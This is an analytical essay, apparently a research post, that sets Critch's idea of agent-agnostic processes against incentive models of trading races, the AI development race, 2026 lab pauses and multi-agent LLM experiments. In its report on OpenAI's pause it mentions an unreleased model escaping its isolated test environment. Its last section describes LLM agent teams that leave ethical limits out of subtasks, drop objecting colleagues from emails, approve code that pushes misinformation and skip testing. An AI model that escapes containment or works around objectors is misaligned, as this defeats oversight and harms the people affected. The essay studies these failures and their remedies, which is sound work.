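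In the example where every seller has a cost of 50, the price doesn't affect the total gain, provided every buyer willing to pay more than 50 eventually trades, but it does determine who gets that gain. At a price of 50 the buyers keep all of it, while at 80 a seller gets 30 from each sale. The total gain can therefore be the same whoever trades, even when it is divided differently. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes an experiment in which people and programs traded in the same market. The market was about as efficient as those in earlier research, but the programs earned around 20% more than the people. This matters for the production web because Christiano's main question was who would end up with the proceeds.

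### What random traders can predict

The random programs also helped to explain the effects of price limits, which standard theory had got wrong. Suppose the equilibrium price is 100 and an authority bans prices above 110. In theory the ban should have no effect, since everyone can still trade at 100. But such limits do affect the market in experiments with people, and economists had assumed this was because people changed their strategies. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder reproduced five of the seven known effects with random programs, which have no strategy to change. A ceiling can matter because sellers who would have started at 150 now have to start lower, so early trades happen at different prices. Once people have settled at the equilibrium, introducing the limit no longer affects prices.

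This is the best evidence so far that describing a process can predict something an equilibrium model doesn't. But economists made the discovery by describing one auction precisely, and it concerns how a market approaches equilibrium more than where it ends up.

Other markets may not behave the same way. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, says that some important market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. In another study that Ladley describes, efficiency fell when traders could take part in several linked markets at once, as the companies in Critch's production web do.

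Cleverer traders can even make a market worse. In 1990 researchers held the Santa Fe Double Auction Tournament for 30 trading programs. The winner, KAPLAN, waited while the others haggled, then took the deal when a bid and an offer were close together. Later experiments let the more profitable programs become more numerous, as Alchian's surviving firms would. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reports that KAPLAN did well in a mixed population, but that efficiency fell once it was in the majority. If every trader waits for the others to haggle, bids and offers stop moving closer together and there are soon no deals to take. The population then fluctuated instead of settling, so fixed rules and strong selection don't guarantee a single outcome.

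A market of random traders would not stay random if the traders could learn. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used machine learning to find strategies that earned more than the simple ones. Incentives help explain why real traders don't bid at random, though they may not be needed to explain why random programs trade efficiently.

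### A race for milliseconds

In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, traders' incentives keep a costly process going. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute, but hardly at all from one millisecond to the next, because each price takes a moment to catch up with the other. Before it does, a fast trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one for a nearly certain profit.

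The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per gap hardly changed, although competition would normally be expected to erode an easy profit. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility instead of declining. Traders had competed over who got the money without reducing the amount available, which Budish and colleagues put at about $75 million a year for this pair of investments alone. One company had spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

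Budish and colleagues trace the race to the exchanges' rules. Trading is continuous, and the exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm is offering to sell at $100 when public news makes the investment worth $101. The firm sends a message to withdraw its offer while nine rivals send messages to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the firm's message arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times it loses $1, even though it had the same information as its rivals and reacted as quickly. To cover these losses, the firm widens the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, and ordinary investors pay for that.

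No firm can end this by refusing to take part. Suppose the ten firms share $100 million a year, and a faster connection costs each of them $5 million. If they all buy it, each still wins a tenth of the races but keeps $5 million instead of $10 million. A firm that refuses while the others buy wins nothing, and a firm that buys alone keeps $95 million. As in the two-firm game, every firm therefore buys, although all would have been better off if none had.

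The race could also recover from a disturbance. As long as each firm keeps $5 million, other firms have a reason to join, until there are 20, each winning $5 million and spending it all on speed. If a regulator then expels five, the remaining 15 win about $6.7 million each, so replacements can enter at a profit. Firms in Budish and colleagues' model enter in this way until spending on speed has used up the prize. A fairly standard equilibrium model therefore already contains the feedback that Critch wants people to look for, though it doesn't predict how soon the replacements would arrive.

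### Competing on price instead of speed

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. An exchange would hold an auction every tenth of a second, for example, treat all orders received since the last one as simultaneous, and match them at a single price. A trader three milliseconds faster than the rest would have an advantage only when news broke during a particular three milliseconds of each hundred. If several traders wanted the same bargain, they would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards what the investment was now worth.

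In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely. They also argued that the design of continuous markets is implicitly based on infinitely fast computers and communications, whereas batching allows for their actual limits.

The model is a very good example for critics of Critch's concept. It explains why the race continues whoever is in it, why faster technology doesn't shrink the prize, and which rule to change. The new rule, a batch auction, makes traders compete harder on price, which benefits investors. Critch's general advice to lower competitive pressure would have missed this solution. Someone who knew only that competitive pressure was the control loop might have tried limiting the number of firms, but two firms would still race each other.

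The defenders can also learn something from the race, because the harm comes from trading programs that do what their owners want. Giving every owner a more faithful program would leave them all racing. The harm is modest, though. Investors pay more to trade, and firms spend money on cables that they could have spent on something useful, but nobody loses control of the economy.

Both studies involve much the same kind of market, which is a little awkward for anyone who credits good outcomes to structure. The continuous double auction that lets random programs trade efficiently also gives clever traders a reason to race. Collecting orders before matching them, which raised efficiency among Gode and Sunder's programs, resembles the remedy for the race. But an exchange that earns money by selling faster connections has a reason to keep trading continuous, so a regulator may have to change the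 rule.

### Explanations that leave out the history

The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed accounts of this kind in *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983). His main example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, who produce 160 young. On average, each male has eight young and each female has two, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. If the tendency is inherited, it spreads until the sexes are about equal in number. If males are in the majority, parents who tend to have daughters will have more grandchildren.

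A causal history would follow the population from its actual starting point. Fisher's argument shows that the population would have reached roughly the same ratio from almost any starting point, so one can explain the ratio without knowing the history. Sober's account supports Critch against anyone who thinks a proper explanation has to say who did what. But Critch's stories don't meet Sober's standard, because they contain nothing like Fisher's arithmetic to show why different starting points lead to the same outcome.

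An equilibrium explanation needs both an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense and a reason why other starting points lead to it. In Alchian's account that reason is bankruptcy, and in the speed race it is the entry of new firms. But the two friends choosing where to eat have two equilibria, so explaining which one they are in requires some of the history. One could define a RAAP quite precisely as a process with an equilibrium explanation that holds regardless of which agents take which roles. That would make Critch's concept respectable, but also a special case of equilibrium explanation, an idea from 1983.

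Explanations like these leave out timing. The model of the speed race doesn't explain why the median gap was 97 milliseconds in 2005 or predict who would build the next cable. Such explanations also treat background conditions as given, such as the exchanges' decision to process messages one at a time. This omission is serious for the production web, where people disagree mainly about whether boards and governments would change its background conditions in time.

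### How efficient do companies have to be?

The later reviewer who ranked *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* among the most important posts on its subject also complained about timing. The reviewer thought that in almost all of Critch's scenarios, a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In reality, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to the changes. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

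Alchian offers a partial answer, since an industry can become efficient without companies choosing efficiency if the inefficient ones close. But this can take a long time. Suppose automated companies have 1% of an industry's sales, and their sales grow 5% a year relative to everyone else's. They need about 94 years to reach half the industry. If their relative growth is 50% a year, they need a little over 11. Automated companies gain share in both cases, but in the slower one governments have several generations to respond.

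An inefficient company may also never close. If the price is 100 and the best company's costs are 80, a company with costs of 88 still makes a profit of 12. Alchian claimed only that surviving companies avoid losses, not that they are the most efficient possible. The threat of bankruptcy forces the less efficient company to change only if rivals cut their prices below 88, or if it needs money from investors who could earn more elsewhere.

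Selection is unusually harsh in the speed race because a trader who arrives a millisecond late gets nothing. A steelmaker that takes a day longer than its rivals to approve a contract may lose a few orders but still sells most of its steel. Critch's companies would drop their human managers as quickly as his stories suggest only if their markets worked more like high-frequency trading than like the steel industry.

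## The race between AI companies

The race to build the most advanced AI could be as harsh as the one between high-frequency traders if the first company to succeed gains a lasting advantage. Critch gives racing on safety, in which developers skip precautions to get ahead, as an example of a RAAP. The example is useful for comparing his concept with incentive analysis because a formal model of this race appeared eight years before his post.

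### How far safety falls

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

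A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going just below *s* − *d*, and would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore holds back if

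*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. For a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The teams could reach the equilibrium in small steps. If the leader starts at complete safety, with a level of 1, the follower can win with a level slightly below 0.8. The leader then goes slightly below 1, and both keep cutting safety. When enmity is 1, they stop only when the follower has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.2. When enmity is 0.5, they stop with the follower at 0.2 and the leader at 0.4, because the follower would then gain nothing by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet, though their model solves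 directly for the end point and doesn't show how long the steps take.

Someone who knew only that competitive pressure was the control loop could predict that safety would fall. The model also predicts how far it would fall, and shows that it may not fall at all if the leader is far enough ahead or the follower doesn't much mind losing.

### Replacing the leader or the follower

Every team in the paper has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. A leader that didn't care who won would still race, because whenever the follower is about to win, the leader can win instead with 0.2 more safety. If the follower's enmity were 1, even this leader would end up at a safety level of 0.2. Replacing the leader with one that has less enmity therefore changes nothing, as Critch's concept suggests. But replacing the follower with a company whose enmity is 0.2 or less removes the danger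 completely. The process is therefore agnostic only about the leader, and one needs the payoffs to see that.

A single-agent fix can also work if it reduces how much safety lowers a team's score. Suppose the leader finds a technique that halves this penalty, so that safety of 0.4 lowers its score by only 0.2. It can then choose 0.4 even against a follower with enmity of 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. The penalty is the alignment tax that Christiano wanted to reduce. If there were no penalty, every team would choose complete safety and the race would do no harm in this model. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify the disaster or the precautions against it. They mention projects that try to give AI values compatible with human ones, but assume only that skimping on precautions makes a disaster more likely. If the disaster were a failure of alignment, competition would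 explain why a team risked it.

Changing the rules helps too. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Suppose a regulator makes both teams choose safety of at least 0.5. The follower can't go lower, so the leader can choose 0.7 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. A minimum of 0.8 would let the leader be completely safe. This is a structural remedy, but it follows directly from the payoffs, like the charge that made two firms keep their loan reviewers.

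Another point from the discussion is that developers have some incentive to build safe systems anyway, because a system must be safe in some ways to work well in the real world. The model leaves out this incentive, since it assumes that every precaution lowers a team's score.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk as it stands before anyone knows which team will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

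| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer in capability. But it reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one. If the maximum capability is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

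Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams know their own capabilities, the race can be safer when they also know their rivals', provided they aren't very hostile to each other. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

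These results make Critch's advice to lower competitive pressure more specific. One could persuade teams to merge, or reduce enmity through joint projects and shared technology. Keeping capabilities secret may help hostile rivals and harm friendlier ones, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also make trust harder to build. One couldn't tell from the description of the race as a RAAP that information would matter, or whether it would help or harm.

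### What the model takes as given

The number of teams in the model is fixed, whereas new firms can enter the high-frequency trading race until they have spent the whole prize on speed. New companies have also entered the AI race. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not exist when the paper came out. Adding it as a sixth team to the table's last row would raise the chance of disaster in the model from 67% to 72%, even if its intentions were good.

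By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the model's terms, safety would raise a team's capability by helping it hire good researchers, instead of only lowering its score.

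There is some evidence for this effect. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of its kind, in 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence while inducing them to race to the top. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead.

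The model also treats each team's enmity as fixed. In a real company, the people who object to cutting corners may leave, and their replacements may object less, so the company could come to care more about winning without any individual changing their mind. Recruitment of the kind Amodei describes would push the other way. Critch's description would lead a researcher to look for such changes in membership, which is a point in its favour. But neither Critch nor the model gives a way to estimate how strong these effects are.

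### Five conditions for a coordination failure

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to specify exactly when competition among well-informed parties leads to collective harm. The paper gives five conditions and argues that they are jointly necessary and sufficient:

1. There are several independent actors.
2. Each faces a choice between two actions, one of which harms the others.
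3. Each does better by choosing the harmful action, whatever the others do.
4. All of them would be better off if all chose the other action.
5. Something makes an agreement hard to enforce.

The two firms deciding whether to drop human review of loans meet the first four conditions, and a regulator who can charge them removes the fifth. Dasdan applies the conditions to working hours as well as AI. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week. Workers now produce about eight times as much per hour as they did then, but they work roughly twice as long as he expected. Dasdan attributes this to competition, because a firm that used higher productivity to shorten hours would lose ground to firms that used it to increase output.

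A list like this answers the charge of vagueness well, because readers can check each item. But Dasdan says that the conditions come from established game theory, so the paper describes coordination failure on AI more precisely without adding anything distinctive to Critch's concept.

The third condition is the hardest to establish for AI. In the race model, a follower with enmity of 0.2 or less prefers to let a leader who is 0.2 ahead win safely, so cutting corners is not always its best choice. Bank runs, one of Dasdan's own cases, also fit the condition poorly. In the standard economic model, depositors withdraw their money only if they expect others to, so a run is more like the friends choosing a restaurant than the firms dropping review.

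Dasdan also rates the intensity of each condition and combines the ratings into a "Tragedy Index". By this index, governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons, but the result is only as reliable as the ratings. The comparison with past arms control is more useful because it identifies specific obstacles. Civilian uses of AI are hard to separate from military ones, a rival's restraint is hard to verify, and new developers can enter fairly easily.

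Dasdan's empirical example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because two countries at war have about as much enmity as the race model allows, and the model already predicts the worst outcome in that case.

In a paper published in December 2025, Dasdan wrote that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but within a year the two leading American companies had both announced one.

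### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had previously promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, replaced this promise with a fairly modest set of safeguards that the company would maintain whatever others did, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

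The race model can show when this argument is right. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and the leader promises complete safety and keeps its promise even if it loses.

| Teams | Disaster if the leader races | Disaster if the leader keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and one rival | 80% | 20% |
| Leader and two rivals, who are 0.05 apart | 80% | 95% |

If the leader promises to stop alone, a single rival can overtake it with safety of just under 0.8, so the promise makes the world much safer, though the leader loses. If there are two rivals close together, they race each other once the leader is out of contention, and the winner can maintain safety of only 0.05. The promise therefore helps when the remaining companies are far apart and does harm when they are close. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart,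 which is closer to the case where the promise does harm.

The policy still promises delay in the opposite situation, where Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as long as it needs to show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely matches the race model's result that the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This resembles the rule under which each of two AIs keeps human review only if the other is certain to do the same.

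Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might have needed later were also beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible", a problem that a company with no rivals would also have faced.

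The new policy also differed less from the old one than it seemed to. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that a footnote to the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The new version didn't weaken any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund worried more that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken their own promises, which would be the ratchet in the model. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May, according to its list of versions.

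### Two companies slow down

People at different companies gave the same reason for not slowing down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. One would expect this if a company's position in the race explained its behaviour better than its character did.

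In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that an upcoming model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Incentive analysis can account for the pause after the fact, because a developer that comes to believe its next step may end in disaster has a selfish reason to wait. But neither the incentive model nor Critch's description would have led anyone to expect a pause that month.

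Many people inside the companies wanted everyone to slow down together. In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that developers must slow capabilities progress. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. He also notes that Amodei's company was winning at the time, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. If companies that would like to slow down together keep racing, that is a bargaining failure, which is easier to describe as such than as a process with a direction of its own.

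On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

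Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead by pausing for six weeks. In the model, a leader can do that, so the delay is consistent with the model. But it doesn't confirm the model, because nobody has measured enmity or converted a lead in weeks into units of safety.

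A stricter test would treat the delay as a disturbance to the race and look at how the companies respond. If competitors gain customers and researchers while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic gives up its higher standard to catch up, the race resembles Critch's walkers. If competitors adopt the higher standard themselves, it is more like Amodei's race to the top. It is too early to tell, because the delay runs until at least January.

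### Why six weeks become two or three days

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

According to Lifland, Anthropic lost little time by delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, because it continued its other research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, then use the improvements when training begins. A company with no rivals could lose just as little time this way, so the delay is not proof that rivals prevent one company from slowing a race.

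The delay's short length doesn't explain much of its small effect either. The estimated effect is about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay, so a six-month delay of the same kind would gain only 9 to 13 days if the effect grew in proportion. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into better models. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. It would have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new model and limits the research itself.

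Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They similarly argue that such waits have a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The 2 to 3 days also cover only the delay in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those could slow the company down more than the delay does.

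For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of computing power that AI companies spend on improving capabilities at 15% would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year. The gap between a year and three days doesn't measure the value of coordination, because the cap both applies to companies in general and restricts research that Anthropic's delay did not restrict. Separating these two effects would require an estimate for a cap at a single company, or for a six-week delay in pretraining at all of them. On Lifland's reasoning, the six-week delay at all companies might still gain only days.

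### How much of a lead there is to spend

Rivals matter much more to another part of Lifland's response. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but the AI Futures Project believes this would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. The race model gives the same argument in simpler form, since a leader whose lead is too short to make its AI safe enough has to change the follower's behaviour. The AI Futures Project would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

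Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not being a few months ahead in research. This lead would survive a delay of several months because the US would still have its chips, but it could disappear if export controls on chips failed.

The race model also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others'. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect slower progress in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If half of a follower's progress came from copying the leader, and the leader stopped for six weeks, its lead might eventually shrink by about three weeks instead of six. A leader can then be more cautious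 than the model suggests. Critch's account also leaves this out because it treats producers as interchangeable, while the effect depends on which company is being copied.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure by building very capable models that score badly on it. An agreement might then slow progress on perplexity while companies kept racing to build more capable models.

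Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors check how each company uses its computing power. In the race model, telling hostile rivals how capable they all are can make them take more risks, so such disclosures could backfire without a limit. An enforceable limit removes much of that danger. If no team may go below a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster can't exceed 20%, no matter how close the teams are or how much they know about each other.

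## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can give a task to one copy of a language model, give the same task to a group of copies, and compare the results. This is close to rerunning the race between AI companies with better-aligned companies in it, which nobody can do. Such experiments test the defenders' central claim, that fixing each agent does not fix the group. In some experiments the agents share one goal, and in others each has its own. The difference matters because incentive analysis is most useful when interests conflict.

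### A team with one goal

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten are requests to a consultancy, based on large enforcement actions by American federal agencies. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from lending within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The other two go to a software team. One is to recommend news articles, where false stories attract more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

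In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email each other, and a communication director writes the proposal. In the software team, a project manager divides the job among coders, who approve one another's work. All the agents in a group run on the same model. The single agent gets the same request, and for the consultancy tasks it also gets a list of the roles and instructions to first simulate a discussion among them. Shen and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini).

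A panel of seven AI models graded the proposals. They scored ethics on eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published statement of how the model should behave, and effectiveness on a rubric from consulting competitions. The researchers scored the software directly by running it on new data and counting the views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the group's average score minus the single agent's.

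| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| News articles | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, groups were more effective and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused the consultancy requests more often, and a refusal earns almost full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap in that setting. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also scored single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for groups, on a sample of 74. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown.

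A high ethics score doesn't always indicate good judgement. On the sepsis task, most single agents running Opus 4.5 wrote a simple prompt that treats everyone by default, which misses almost no cases but does little to distinguish patients who need treatment from those who don't.

The scores also don't measure intent alignment. In one run of the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed financial education instead. A group wrote a plan to concentrate on areas with household incomes below $45,000, with paperwork to defend this to regulators. The group was arguably more intent-aligned, since the bank had asked for profit. Its plan would leave borrowers worse off, and an AI that served the bank more faithfully would not help them because they had no part in the request.

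### How the ethical constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues identified two causes from the transcripts. One is that a manager dividing up a task tends to leave the ethical constraint out of the subtasks. In one run of the news task, the team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which gave higher priority to articles that were more likely to be false. Of the top 50 recommendations, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent and the task's limit of 5%. This looks more like a mix-up than a decision to promote false articles for views, as the coder may have thought the list was for moderators to check.

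The other cause is that agents who notice a problem fail to correct the others. One coder asked a colleague to approve a script that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical objections, but agents with narrow tasks ignored the objections and then left the objectors out of later emails, along with agents who refused to take part.

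When one member's refusal disturbs the process, the group recovers by working around that member. This is the closest thing to Critch's control loop in these experiments, and it would explain why making one member more scrupulous might achieve little. One could test how much the loop matters by preventing agents from dropping a colleague from their emails and seeing whether the proposals improve.

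In other respects the result doesn't look agent-agnostic. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies, roles and connections, and these differences had little effect on the gap. The agents' prompts and models mattered more. Ethics scores were lower in groups where more members were prompted to ignore ethics, and replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. Among groups, then, behaviour depended less on who reported to whom than on which model the agents used, which is roughly the reverse of what Critch's concept suggests.

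### Whose job is it to check?

In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, four of them newer than Opus 4.5, and tried to repair the teams. In their version of the sepsis task, the team should catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient, two goals that conflict sharply. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment costs $4,000 per patient while discharge costs $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so a team that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases.

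A team of one manager and eight coders caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent. The difference was about 1 percentage point for Sonnet 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1, 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. With 28 cases, a 59-point difference means the team missed 16 or 17 more than the single agent. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of any model, so neither general capability nor good behaviour on one task predicts how a team will behave on another.

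Several remedies, including a group chat, peer review, and safety-focused peer review, failed to close the gap reliably on the sepsis task. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't work either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager brought all five back to about the level of a single agent.

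Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found. They usually kept to their assigned modules, which is often desirable, because an agent that rewrites others' work whenever it disagrees would be dangerous in a different way.

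The agents share one goal, so each cell of a payoff table would show the same payoff for all of them, and none could gain at another's expense. The simplest incentive analysis would therefore predict that the group behaves as well as the single agent.

An economist could do better by assuming that checking the finished system takes effort. Suppose checking lowers an agent's utility by 1, and a safe system raises every agent's utility by 10. An agent working alone will check, but in a team of nine, each would prefer that another agent did it. In the equilibrium where all nine behave alike, each checks with a probability of 25%, and nobody checks 7.5% of the time. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In another equilibrium, one particular agent always checks and the rest never do, and appointing a safety lead is a good way to reach it.

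So the model explains the remedy that worked, but it also predicts that telling every coder to take responsibility would work, and that failed. If every agent valued safety at 100 instead of 10, there would be only a 0.6% chance that no agent checked. The instruction should therefore have helped a great deal, unless it didn't make the agents value safety more. The model's main assumption is also doubtful, because nobody had given these agents a reason to avoid the work of checking.

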